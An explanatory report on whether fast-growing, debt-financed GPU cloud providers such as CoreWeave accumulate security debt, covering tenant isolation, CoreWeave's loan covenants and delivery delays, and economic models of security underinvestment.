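# Security Debt at Fast-Growing, Debt-Financed GPU Cloud Providers

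## Neoclouds, security debt and the claim that links them

A neocloud is a young cloud company whose main business is renting out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in artificial intelligence. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN are among the largest. The word came into use around 2024, and by April 2025 analysts at S&P Global had identified more than 54 such companies (Struta, 2025). Their customers include startups and companies with their own data centers, such as Microsoft. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) put Microsoft's spending at neoclouds at about $200 million a month.

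Microsoft is itself a hyperscaler, one of the largest general-purpose cloud companies, along with Amazon, Google and sometimes Oracle. Hyperscalers sell GPU time alongside databases, storage, office software and many other products to every kind of business. A neocloud sells GPU time, plus the fast networks and scheduling software that large AI jobs need, generally at a lower price. According to *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026), neoclouds build mainly with borrowed money, while hyperscalers spend from their own balance sheets.

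CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists 10 data centers with about 70 megawatts of active power at the end of 2023, and 43 with more than 850 megawatts two years later. Annual revenue rose from $229 million to $5.1 billion over the same period, but the company lost $1.2 billion in 2025. It finances most of its equipment with loans backed by take-or-pay contracts, under which customers must pay for reserved capacity once CoreWeave has delivered it, whether or not they use it.

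Critics argue that GPU cloud providers growing quickly on borrowed money put off security work to meet delivery dates, and so accumulate what engineers call security debt.

### What tenants rent, and what keeps them apart

A tenant is a customer whose work runs on a provider's machines, often beside other customers' work. Tenant isolation is the set of controls that stop one tenant from seeing or affecting another's data and machines. Which controls matter most depends on what the tenant has rented.

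| Way of renting | What the tenant gets | What keeps tenants apart |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Whole physical servers, with full administrator rights and no layer of virtual machines run by the provider | Settings on the shared network and storage, locks on the servers' management controls, and a thorough wipe before the next tenant arrives |
| Virtual machines | A software imitation of a server; several can run on one physical machine | The hypervisor (the program that divides up the machine), plus network and storage settings |
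| Containers | A packaged program that runs on the same operating system as other tenants' programs | Restrictions inside that one operating system |
| Shared Kubernetes cluster | Part of a group of servers that Kubernetes, a widely used open-source program, manages for several tenants at once | Access rules inside Kubernetes, and rules about which programs may connect to each other |

These barriers differ in strength. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested clusters from 25 providers for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, they object to any design in which a single mistake gives one tenant access to another's data. They put containers in that category when nothing else separates the tenants, and virtual machines too, though they consider those less serious. They write that the leading AI labs choose bare metal for this reason and generally allow the provider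 only read access.

Burch and Margulies also find that bare metal is now the most popular form, but they attribute this to price, because AI companies would rather bring their own software than pay extra for someone else's. Both explanations are probably true, but of different customers. With bare metal, no other tenants share the machine, but the provider still runs the network, the storage and the controls for restarting and reinstalling servers. CoreWeave, for instance, runs its Kubernetes service on bare metal with no hypervisor, and relies on data processing units, small computers attached to each server's network connection, to keep tenants separate.

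A failure at that boundary could expose a tenant's model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. These can be the most valuable thing an AI company owns, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The failure could also expose training data, which may include private records, and credentials such as passwords and access keys, which let an intruder move on to the tenant's other systems. Some tenants use rented GPUs to answer questions from the public, so it could also expose the prompts of people who may never have heard of the neocloud. Nanos and colleagues found one such tenant on a badly exposed cluster. They point out that an intruder there might change the answers as well as read the questions, which is dangerous if the person asking has a coding agent that runs any commands it receives.

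### Security debt

The debt comparison comes from programming. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, described investment software that a small team released early and then rewrote piece by piece as they understood it better. Cunningham compared releasing immature code to taking out a loan. It speeds things up and does little harm if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. Until then, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest", and enough interest can halt a whole engineering department.

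Researchers later applied the idea to security. Martinez, Quintano and colleagues (2021), in *Security Debt*, reviewed 22 publications and concluded that a team incurs security debt when it applies limited solutions, intentionally or unintentionally, to reach the level of security a system needs in operation. They treat the interest on this debt as added risk, rather than the extra work Cunningham described, and the team suffers the consequences mainly when someone exploits the weakness.

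Ruohonen, Abdullahi and Tiwari (2025) write in *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* that security debt is not a well-defined concept. Kruke's lecture *Security Debt in Practice* quotes a practitioner who described it as the gap between how secure a system should be and how secure it is. By that definition, nearly every computer system has security debt. For judging neoclouds, it is more useful to define the term narrowly, as known or foreseeable security work that someone has put off and that becomes riskier or costlier to do the longer it waits.

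Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* defines security debt as known vulnerabilities left unresolved for more than a year. Across 1.6 million applications, Veracode found such debt at 82% of organizations, up from 74% a year earlier, and in 49% of applications. Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing these flaws, and its scans cover application code rather than the wiring and settings of data centers. Even so, finding security debt at a neocloud proves very little, because most organizations have some. Critics need to show that neoclouds have more of it than comparable companies, or a more dangerous kind.

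The one-year rule also fits neoclouds badly. CoreWeave's active power grew from about 360 to more than 850 megawatts during 2025, so at year-end more than half of that capacity had been running for less than twelve months. No flaw introduced with the newer capacity could yet count as debt under Veracode's definition, even if staff had known about it from the start.

### Principal and interest on one password

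Most data-center servers contain a controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. These controllers are on a separate management network. Suppose a provider installs 1,000 servers whose controllers all have the same default password, and the launch team puts off changing it.

The principal is the work of fixing this, which means setting a new password on each controller and updating every tool that logs in with the old one. Before launch, this might take an engineer a day. A year later the provider may have 5,000 servers, along with forgotten scripts that stop working when the password changes, so the principal has grown. Martinez and colleagues add that repaying it can also mean changing a process. Here, someone would have to rewrite the installation routine, or the next thousand servers would arrive with the same password.

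The interest on this debt is the risk the provider runs until it changes the password. As an invented example, if each month there is a 0.5% chance that an intruder reaches the management network and uses the password, and the damage would be $20 million, then waiting costs an average of $100,000 a month. Over a year, the chance of an intrusion is about 6% and the expected loss is nearly $1.2 million, while the delay saves only a day's work. But in about 94 years out of 100, no intrusion happens. Unlike a borrower who pays a bank every month, the provider pays nothing until there is an intrusion, and then bears the whole loss at once.

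### Choice, ignorance and error

The password could have stayed in place for different reasons. The engineer may have known about it and listed it to be fixed after the launch. Nobody on the team may have known that the controllers had passwords. Or someone may have run the right script with a typo that made it miss forty machines.

Programmers have argued for years about which of these should be called debt. In the 2009 video *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham complained that people had misread the idea as permission to write bad code and tidy it up later. Robert Martin, a writer on programming, wanted to keep the word for considered decisions and said that a mess made in ignorance is just a mess. Martin Fowler replied to him in *Technical Debt Quadrant* (2009). Fowler thought the word worked for both cases, and preferred to ask whether a debt was prudent or reckless and whether the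 team had taken it on deliberately or inadvertently.

For neoclouds, the reason a flaw exists affects what it is evidence of. If deadlines were squeezing out security work, we would expect to see deliberate postponements. A flaw that comes from not knowing what any competent operator knows is still security debt, because the work was foreseeable, but it suggests inexperience more than pressure. A typing mistake becomes debt only if someone notices it and doesn't fix it. An outside tester who finds a default password can't tell which of these caused it without asking the provider. Providers occasionally explain, and one told Nanos and colleagues that it had left out a network security key in the rush to hand over the machines.

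### The claim as a chain

Spelled out, the critics' argument has four links.

1. A neocloud borrows to buy GPUs and signs contracts to deliver them, and both tie its income to delivery dates.
2. With a deadline close and skilled staff scarce, people put off the security work that does not hold up the launch.
3. Nobody goes back to do it, because the next launch has already started.
4. Attackers find what the staff left undone, and use it.

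All four have to hold. Someone who is 80% sure of each and treats them as independent should be only about 41% sure of the whole.

The easiest part of the claim to accept is that deadlines exist. CoreWeave's committed contracts generally start on a fixed date or when it delivers the capacity, and take-or-pay income begins only after delivery. Loan terms can make delays even more expensive.

There is also some evidence that deadlines displace security work, though it comes from outside the industry. For *Security Debt in Practice*, Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood (2025) interviewed 22 software practitioners in ten countries about why vulnerabilities stay unfixed. Twelve blamed lack of time, the most common answer. Eleven mentioned poor or missing security requirements, and five mentioned a lack of expertise. These are opinions from a small sample, and the study deliberately excluded networks.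 They suggest that deadlines crowd out security work at ordinary software companies, so this may happen even without GPU loans.

Veracode found that about 42% of flaws were still open after a year, but this figure covers organizations in general, not neoclouds. The claim that such flaws lead to real attacks is harder to support. In a test at one provider, Nanos and colleagues got from one tenant's machines into another's, but they owned both accounts.

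### Other explanations for the same flaws

Inexperience could produce much of what the critics describe. Burch and Margulies count a shoemaker, a whiskey importer, a recruitment website and a television production company among the recent entrants to the business, along with former cryptocurrency miners, who do know how to run a building full of hardware. Companies this new to the business would make mistakes even without debt or time pressure. In the earlier research that Boufaied and colleagues reviewed, lack of security awareness was the most commonly cited cause of security debt, ahead of deadlines. Some flaws also save no time. For example, on the cluster with the missing key, another wrong setting stopped the tenant's own four machines from testing their links to each other, which looks more like confusion than a shortcut.

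Customers may also demand little security. Buyers press small neoclouds to match or undercut the prices of the big ones, and a provider that cannot charge for security has little reason to spend on it, whether or not it owes money. Three of the practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed said the client's wishes largely determined whether they fixed a flaw now or later. This explanation fits small customers better than large ones, since Nanos and colleagues report that the security chiefs of AI labs now take part in contract negotiations.

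Neoclouds and hyperscalers run much of the same software from Nvidia and from open-source projects, so they inherit the same flaws. Ruohonen and colleagues make a similar point about Red Hat, a long-established software company, arguing that much of its security debt may originate in the open-source projects whose code it distributes. Nanos and colleagues found an Nvidia driver on Microsoft's Azure that was older than the minimum safe version, even though Microsoft has ample money and experience. Researchers who leave hyperscalers out of the comparison will mistake some problems that all clouds have for problems specific to neoclouds.

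### Growth is one cause and debt another

Fast growth and heavy borrowing could each do damage without the other, though critics tend to mention them together. A fast-growing neocloud that raised all its money by selling shares would still open data centers faster than it could train people to secure them. An indebted company that had stopped growing would have no launches to rush, but it might cut its security budget to meet the next loan payment. Ruohonen and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a larger collection of software brings a larger security debt, which would be an effect of size and not of borrowing.

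Evidence about neoclouds alone can hardly separate the effects of debt from those of growth, because the companies that borrow most usually build fastest. If growth is the main cause, security flaws should cluster in new sites, and rapidly expanding hyperscalers should have them too. If debt matters in its own right, then of two providers growing at the same speed, the one with tighter loan terms should have more unfinished security work. The most likely explanation may be that debt does harm indirectly, by letting a company grow faster than it otherwise could. In that case, a slower building schedule would help, but easier repayment terms would not help much.

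## How loans backed by GPU contracts make late delivery costly

CoreWeave usually pays for GPUs with delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs), which a borrower draws in stages as it buys and deploys equipment. The GPUs and the customer's contract serve as collateral. CoreWeave said DDTL 5.0, which it signed in May 2026, was designed to align funding with the deployment schedule and the useful life of the GPUs. If a data center opens late, CoreWeave still owes interest on the money it has already drawn while it waits for income from the contract.

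### From the first draw to repayment

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), the contract for DDTL 5.0, lets a subsidiary borrow up to $3.1 billion. In simplified form, the loan works as follows.

1. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to own the GPUs and assigns the customer contracts to it. The subsidiary keeps its own books and bank accounts, and the lenders approve at least one independent manager or director.
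2. The subsidiary orders servers and asks for a draw. The lenders pay only if it is not in default and the draw stays within a limit based on the GPUs it is buying.
3. CoreWeave installs the servers. Once the customer accepts them, its take-or-pay obligation begins.
4. The customer pays into an account over which the lenders have rights. Each month the money goes out in a fixed order.
5. CoreWeave, the parent company, receives what is left, provided the subsidiary meets further conditions.

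A delay can block borrowing at several of these points. For at least one of the customer contracts the loan covers, the subsidiary faces an extra condition if it has not finished certain work in a data hall by the date the customer is due to get access. It cannot draw more for that phase until the customer confirms in writing that it has accepted the clusters. For some secondary equipment, the subsidiary cannot draw at all while services to the customer are materially delayed. A provider that falls behind may therefore lose access to borrowed money while it is still paying contractors to catch up.

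The agreement also requires a monthly report on construction and installation. The subsidiary must make commercially reasonable efforts to get customers to accept clusters promptly, and must then bill them promptly. If it defaults, the lenders can cancel the undrawn part of the loan, demand immediate repayment of the rest and take the collateral.

### A monthly test of punctuality

DDTL 3.0 is an older loan, dating from July 2025, that pays for equipment serving OpenAI. Its terms changed with CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), signed on December 31, 2025. The amended loan has several covenants, which are conditions whose breach gives lenders rights, up to demanding early repayment. The one most sensitive to delay is the contract realization ratio:

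(amounts billed or received under the customer contract + new equity) ÷ amounts projected for the matching period

New equity here means money the subsidiary's owner puts in. Each month the lenders check the ratio over the three most recent full months, and it must be at least 0.85.

Suppose CoreWeave's financial model projected $300 million in revenue for the period, but some of the machines were late and the subsidiary billed only $240 million. The ratio of actual to projected revenue is 240 ÷ 300 = 0.80. To pass, revenue has to reach 0.85 × $300 million = $255 million, so the parent must put in $15 million. The money stays inside the subsidiary, so it isn't a fine, but the parent can't spend it on anything else, including the security team.

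The covenant leaves little room for delay. If billing is spread evenly and all of the capacity is late, the provider has about two weeks, or 15% of three months, before it fails the test. A full month's delay would cut billing to $200 million and raise the equity needed to $55 million. If only part of the capacity is late, the provider has longer. The first test was stricter because it multiplied a single month's figures by three, so a delay of less than five days to the whole project would have been enough to fail it.

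The loan's "matching period" is offset by twelve months. The amendment compares what the subsidiary bills in months 1 to 3 with the cash that the model projected for months 13 to 15. It uses a "net 360 basis", which normally means that the customer pays 360 days after the bill, so a bill sent in March 2026 would bring in cash in March 2027. Without the offset, the lenders would be comparing new bills with cash from a period before the customer owed anything. The offset also means that a late cluster shows up in the next few monthly tests instead of a year later when the cash fails to arrive, because the subsidiary can't bill for it.

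The projections come from a financial model that CoreWeave delivered by November 20, 2025, and could adjust only until the amendment took effect. CoreWeave already knew about some delays by then, so the test measures further delays against a schedule that allowed for those it knew about.

### Debt payments, minimum cash and cures

| Term of the amended DDTL 3.0 | Requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
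| Contract realization ratio | At least 0.85 | Monthly from February 2026 |
| Debt service coverage ratio | At least 1.40 | Monthly from October 2027 |
| Minimum cash | $100 million, falling to $75 million and then $50 million | The reductions come in August 2027 and August 2028 |
| New equity to make up a shortfall | No limit at first, then in at most three of any four consecutive months | The limit began on October 28, 2026 |

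The debt service coverage ratio is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. A $1 billion loan at 8% interest, repaid in equal monthly installments over five years, has installments of about $20 million, so a ratio of 1.40 requires about $28 million a month in available cash. The covenant probably starts so late because the 360-day payment terms let customers pay about a year after they are billed, which leaves little cash in the first year.

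Lenders use the term "cure" for a payment of new equity that repairs a failed test. The realization ratio counts equity that arrives during the same three months as the billing, so one payment can help with three monthly tests in a row. Since October 28, however, CoreWeave has had to get through at least one month in every four without such help. Under these rules, new equity can still cure a brief delay but may not cure a long one, however much money the parent has.

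During a cure under DDTL 5.0, the lenders cannot demand early repayment, but they don't have to lend more. For a provider in the middle of a building program, a pause in lending could do more harm than the cure itself.

### The price of one month

DDTL 3.0 charges 4 percentage points over the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR), a benchmark for dollar loans. If SOFR is 4%, the borrower pays 8%, or $80 million a year on $1 billion. While the GPUs bought with that $1 billion sit idle, interest costs about $6.7 million a month. CoreWeave's August 2026 loan charges 5.5 points over SOFR, which raises the monthly cost to about $7.9 million at the same SOFR.

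The provider avoids most of this if it learns of the delay early enough to put off buying the GPUs. The fee on the undrawn part of the August loan is 0.5% a year, or about $400,000 a month on $1 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). A delay in pouring concrete therefore costs much less than a delay in the last weeks, when the GPUs are in the building and staff are configuring the network. Much of the security work also has to happen in those weeks.

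Late delivery delays more money in customer payments than it adds in interest. In the example above, a loan with coverage of 1.40 needs about $28 million a month from the customer, and none of that comes in before delivery. Holding back the launch for one week of security tests would delay about $6.5 million of customer payments while about $1.5 million of interest accrued. The tests themselves might cost a tiny fraction of either sum, but the delay would give a manager reason to ask whether they could wait.

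Debt raises the cost of late delivery, but the customer contract would make lateness expensive even without debt. A provider that had paid for its GPUs by selling shares would lose the same customer payments if it delivered late, but it would owe no interest, and no lender could stop its funding or demand its equipment.

### Whether a late provider can lose the customer

The worst outcome for a borrower is losing the customer. Under DDTL 5.0, the subsidiary defaults if a customer contract ends completely before its normal end date, for any reason. The subsidiary has 90 days to replace some lesser contracts, but that grace period does not apply when a customer contract ends completely.

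CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025 and separate from the March 2025 agreement behind DDTL 3.0, gives an idea of when this could happen. Either side can terminate if the other commits a material breach and does not cure it in time, though a party making its best efforts gets longer. Late delivery could presumably become such a breach, but the general terms set no number of days after which it would.

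They are more exact about events outside CoreWeave's control, such as natural disasters and government restrictions. If one of these causes a delay of 30 consecutive days, OpenAI can cancel the affected order and recover any prepaid fees that CoreWeave has not yet earned. OpenAI owes nothing for services that CoreWeave does not perform because of the event. A storm that flooded a building site might qualify if CoreWeave could not reasonably have worked around it.

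Any credits for late delivery are most likely in the order forms for each block of capacity. These forms override the general terms where the two conflict, and their contents are confidential under the agreement. Nebius, by contrast, disclosed in 2025 that Microsoft could cancel capacity under one of their contracts if Nebius failed to deliver it by the agreed date and could not replace it.

Customers may not want to use their right to cancel. When GPUs are scarce, a tenant who cancels a cluster that is two months late may wait longer for another one. But the right still gives the customer leverage in negotiation, and a lender can't be sure that the customer won't use it.

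### The delays of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, CoreWeave told investors that an outside developer had fallen behind on data centers it was building for the company. CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year, and its shares fell about 16% the next day. They fell again in December, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported delays at a site in Denton, Texas, intended for OpenAI. A shareholder class action filed in January 2026 alleges that CoreWeave overstated its ability to meet demand and played down the risk of relying on an outside developer.

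For a company worth tens of billions of dollars, a 16% fall in the share price costs shareholders billions, far more than the interest on idle GPUs. Executives who own shares lose money too. This pressure may be the strongest reason to hurry. It comes from having promised fast growth and does not depend on loans, because investors would also sell shares in a debt-free company that missed its forecast.

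CoreWeave said the customer affected by the delay had accepted a later schedule and end date, so the contract kept its full value. Nebius and IREN had their own delays in 2026, so late delivery is not limited to CoreWeave or to one developer.

### Relief from the lenders, with conditions

Lenders also eased the loan's terms. In a filing quoted by the brokerage site iTiger, CoreWeave said the December amendment brought the loan into line with the delivery schedule from its November earnings call. The amendment moved the first coverage test to October 31, 2027, and the first realization test to February 28, 2026, and lowered the minimum cash for March and April 2026 to $100 million. Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* (2026) adds that CoreWeave could use unlimited equity cures until late October.

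Every lender in the loan consented. They had good reason to, since half-installed GPUs are poor collateral and the customer was still willing to pay. This suggests that a provider does not necessarily lose everything if it misses a date. A manager who expects lenders to adjust the terms has less reason to drop security work to save a week.

But lenders asked for more oversight in return. CoreWeave's amendment required monthly updates, from December 2025 to May 2026, to a schedule attached to the loan. A company officer had to certify each update within five business days of the end of the month, and CoreWeave had to make commercially reasonable efforts to have its on-site construction consultant confirm it. The officer would have needed to know exactly how far behind the site was, and so, probably, would everyone who reported to that officer.

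The amendment also requires CoreWeave to get consent from Morgan Stanley and MUFG, the two banks that arranged the loan, before changing a material provision of the customer contract in a way that matters to the lenders. This requirement applies for as long as each bank keeps more than half of its original share of the loan, and the banks may not withhold consent unreasonably. A new delivery date could well count as a change that needs consent, so CoreWeave and OpenAI might have to ask the banks before agreeing to another postponement, including one to leave more time for testing.

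### The case that matched contracts make these loans safe

Supporters of this kind of borrowing argue that it is safer than it looks. CoreWeave signs a customer first and then borrows against the contract, so it knows roughly how much money will come in and when. A neocloud that bought GPUs before finding customers could end up with machines that nobody wanted.

The ratings agencies have accepted at least some of this argument. In March 2026, CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan that it described as the first of its type with an investment-grade rating. The loan is non-recourse, so the lenders can generally claim only the subsidiary's assets, not CoreWeave's. DDTL 3.0 protects CoreWeave less, because CoreWeave is a guarantor.

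Matching reduces the risk that customers will not come, but not the risk of being late, since the customer starts paying only once the machines are ready. A provider with a signed contract can lose a great deal by missing the date, whereas one with no customer waiting could take an extra month without letting a customer down. This matters for security debt because the financially safest loans may also have the firmest deadlines.

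Contract lengths also match loan terms less closely than before. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), the contracts behind earlier DDTLs lasted until the debt was due. The August 2026 loan, DDTL 5.5, runs for about five years, but its contracts average about three. CoreWeave will have to renew them or find other customers for the remaining two years. The law firm, which advised CoreWeave on the loan, takes this as a sign that lenders are confident in the demand for GPUs. The Energy Mag points out that lenders now bear the risk that customers leave and that the capacity rents for less.

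CoreWeave said that shorter contracts would let it serve a wider range of customers, including large companies that prefer not to commit for long. It also reported that investors had wanted to lend more than it sought. But those investors charged 1.5 percentage points more than on DDTL 3.0, and the ratings of Ba2 and BB+ were below investment grade.

### CoreWeave's position in late 2026

CoreWeave's total debt was $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By late in the year it was about $46.9 billion. In a single quarter, the company owed $846 million in interest but earned only $207 million in operating income, about a quarter of that amount. It had to cover the rest with other funds, such as cash on hand, customer prepayments, new shares or more borrowing.

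A fast-growing company can run like this for a while. Much of the debt pays for equipment that has just started to earn money or hasn't yet. Analysts expected revenue of nearly $13 billion for 2026, about two and a half times 2025's. But the gap closes only if new capacity starts earning on schedule.

In October, investors began to doubt that it would close. On October 14, CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 15%. The next day the yield on one of its bonds passed 16%, above the level that usually indicates distress, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). A bond's yield rises as its price falls. Another CoreWeave bond, sold in June at a yield of 9.675%, was yielding about 15%. The shares fell by more than 25% over five trading days, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026).

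Some of this had little to do with CoreWeave. In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (2026), Phillips and Peck found the immediate cause hard to identify, but noted that an unexpectedly high inflation figure had pushed up interest rates the same day. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) reported that a fund tracking risky US corporate bonds had slipped into a loss for the year. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company and act irrationally.

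That week, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 10% of the insured amount per year, from which Reuters derived a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. A simple formula gives that result if creditors would recover half their money in a bankruptcy, and about 57% if they would recover 40%. Sellers of this insurance also charge extra for bearing the risk, so the true probability is probably lower than either figure.

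The fall in the bonds' price made new funding more expensive for CoreWeave, which had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $35 billion and $39 billion. Most of its ways of paying for that depend on investors' confidence. The fall did not directly raise the cost of the existing GPU loans, because each DDTL charges a set margin over SOFR. DDTL 5.0 also requires the borrower to hedge at least 95% of the expected balance against changes in interest rates once the draw period ends.

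DDTL 3.0's limit on equity cures took effect two weeks after the shares fell. If CoreWeave delivers late now, it has fewer chances to make up the shortfall with new equity, and raising the money for it by selling shares or bonds would cost more than in the summer. CoreWeave was therefore probably under more pressure to deliver on time at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, when the lenders granted their relief.

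A provider can borrow less if customers pay for capacity in advance, and these prepayments carry no loan covenants. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments, roughly a quarter of its planned capital spending for the year. But if a customer cancels because of a long delay, the provider may have to refund money it has already spent on GPUs.

### Where security appears in the terms

These loans do include some security requirements. CoreWeave's agreement for DDTL 5.0 requires the subsidiary to comply with data protection laws, keep written policies for doing so, and make any repairs that the authorities require. The subsidiary must also hold the types of insurance listed in a schedule and certify before each draw that this insurance is in force. The data protection clause makes an exception for failures that would not be expected to have a material adverse effect. That exception could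 easily cover a cluster with a known weakness that nobody has yet exploited.

CoreWeave's customer contract with OpenAI is stricter. CoreWeave promises safeguards at least as rigorous as the industry standards for similar cloud services, and enough staff to do the work. Its liability for breaking the security standards has a separate limit. OpenAI can terminate the contract if CoreWeave commits a material breach and does not fix it. If a contract behind DDTL 5.0 had similar terms and were terminated for such a breach, the loan would be in default, so CoreWeave could lose its financing over a serious enough security failure.

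Weak security would cause trouble with lenders only if it led to a serious failure and a customer found out and decided to leave. Late delivery can cause that trouble without any of these. If the launch team spends two extra weeks changing the passwords on a thousand server controllers, the next realization ratio falls, whereas the ratio does not change if the team leaves the passwords as they are.

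## Why an indebted provider might spend too little on security

Leaving default passwords on server controllers does not hurt a provider's loan ratios, but it does risk a breach. The provider's owners would normally pay something to reduce that risk. The amount depends on how much of the damage they would bear, and debt is one of several things that can reduce their share.

### How much security is worth buying

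No company can prevent every breach, and one that tried would spend more on prevention than the breaches would cost. To say that a provider spends too little, we need some idea of the right amount. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave an influential way to work it out. In their model, a company chooses its security spending, z, to make this total as small as possible:

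z + S(z, v) × L

Here v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) is that probability after it spends an extra z. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The total is what the company spends plus what it still expects to lose.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it. A company should keep spending until one more dollar would lower its expected loss by only a dollar.

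They tried two families of formula for S, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how well the spending works. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved the same limit for any S that never rises with spending and is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Lelarge expects S to be log-convex because independent protections each cut the risk by some percentage, and a sensible company buys the best value first.

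The limit applies only if the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about its average loss and not about how much the loss might vary. A more cautious company would spend more. The company must also already have basic security that it can add to in small amounts. A company that expects to lose $10 million should buy an $8 million system that would remove the whole risk, even though the system costs 80% of the expected loss. A separate management network for a new data center is probably closer to this case than to a small addition.

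Gordon and Loeb also left out catastrophic losses and did not consider investments that protect several sets of information whose risks are connected. Both omissions matter for neoclouds, where one flaw in tenant isolation could expose many tenants at once.

Spending little on a badly protected system can even make sense for the company. In the second family of formulas, the most vulnerable systems cost too much to protect. With one set of values and an L of $400,000, the company should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. A provider in that position might do better to close an insecure cluster than to keep repairing it.

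### An invented example

The simplest formula in the first family is S = v/(z + 1), with z in millions of dollars. As an illustration, suppose that v is 0.2 and an attack is certain, so L equals the loss from a breach. Suppose also that a breach would cause $500 million of damage, of which the provider would bear $50 million and its tenants the rest.

The total, z + 0.2L/(z + 1), is smallest when 0.2L/(z + 1)² = 1, so the best amount to spend is z = √(0.2L) − 1. When L is 50, that is √10 − 1, or about $2.2 million. If the provider also counted its tenants' losses, L would be 500 and the best amount would be √100 − 1, or $9 million.

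| Whose losses count | L | Best spending | Chance of a breach | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $500 million | $9.00 million | 2.0% | $19.0 million |
| The provider's, with no debt | $50 million | $2.16 million | 6.3% | $33.8 million |
| The owners', with a 30% chance that lenders own the firm when the loss falls | $35 million | $1.65 million | 7.6% | $39.4 million |
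| The owners', when their whole stake is worth $20 million | $20 million | $1.00 million | 10.0% | $51.0 million |

The last column adds the spending to the expected damage, including damage to tenants. With no spending, the expected damage would be $100 million, so even the owners in the table who spend the least prevent about half of it.

### Losses that fall on tenants

Debt causes only a small part of the underspending in the example. The debt-free provider already spends $6.84 million less than the best amount for everyone, and the 30% chance of losing the firm to lenders reduces spending by only another $0.52 million. The proportions would change with different numbers, but any provider whose tenants bear most of the damage has this problem, including hyperscalers. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise warned that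 private companies may rationally invest too little in cybersecurity because some of the harm falls on others.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares how countries handled disputes over cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. A provider with a bigger security budget than another is therefore not always better protected.

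A customer contract can move some of the loss back to the provider. If the provider in the example were liable for $200 million instead of $50 million, it would spend about $5.3 million on security.

### When lenders get part of the benefit

Debt overhang is the tendency of indebted firms to pass up worthwhile spending because part of the benefit would go to lenders. Myers set out the theory in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1976). Suppose a company has only one asset, the chance to invest $10 million in a project worth $15 million, and it owes $8 million. The project would create $5 million of value, but the owners would put in $10 million and have only $7 million left after paying the lenders, so they refuse.

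Few companies are in such a bad position, but Myers argued that a milder version of the problem arises whenever a company might not repay its debt. Anything that makes the company more valuable also makes repayment more likely, so lenders gain without paying for it. This applies to ordinary running costs such as maintenance, recruitment and training as well as to big projects. The effect is strongest for spending that reduces the company's risk, as most security spending does, because lower risk helps lenders even if the company becomes no more valuable.

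In the third row of the table, the provider might fail for a reason unrelated to security, such as a fall in GPU rents. There is a 30% chance that lenders will own the provider by the time the loss occurs. The current owners therefore count only 70% of the $50 million and spend $1.65 million.

That result depends on the owners bearing the full cost of security but getting only 70% of the benefit. This is reasonable if they have to put in new money or could have paid themselves the cash as a dividend. If the cash would have stayed in the company anyway, they had only a 70% chance of keeping it, so their expected cost also falls to 70% and the best amount to spend is again $2.16 million.

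For the same reason, Myers thought that limits on dividends could partly solve the problem. CoreWeave's GPU loans place similar limits on payouts. When a subsidiary is free to pass its spare cash to the parent, every dollar it spends on security costs the parent a dollar, but the parent has less to lose from that spending when the loan blocks the payout.

A 30% chance of default is also high for a single year, even for CoreWeave. In October 2026, Reuters derived a nearly 63% chance that the company would default within five years, which is about 18% a year if the risk is constant. At 18%, the owners in the example would spend $1.86 million. They would spend nothing only if the chance reached 90%.

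Debt reduces security spending by more dollars when the provider is liable for more of the damage. If the provider bore the full $500 million, a 30% chance of losing the firm would cut its spending from $9 million to about $7.4 million.

Lenders could try to require the right amount of security spending in the loan contract. Myers doubted that such clauses would work, because outsiders can rarely tell whether an investment was worthwhile and managers can always give a pessimistic assessment. Lenders can instead monitor the company closely, but they pass the cost on through the interest rate. Owners may still accept strict terms meant to keep them from underinvesting later, if those terms let them borrow at a lower rate.

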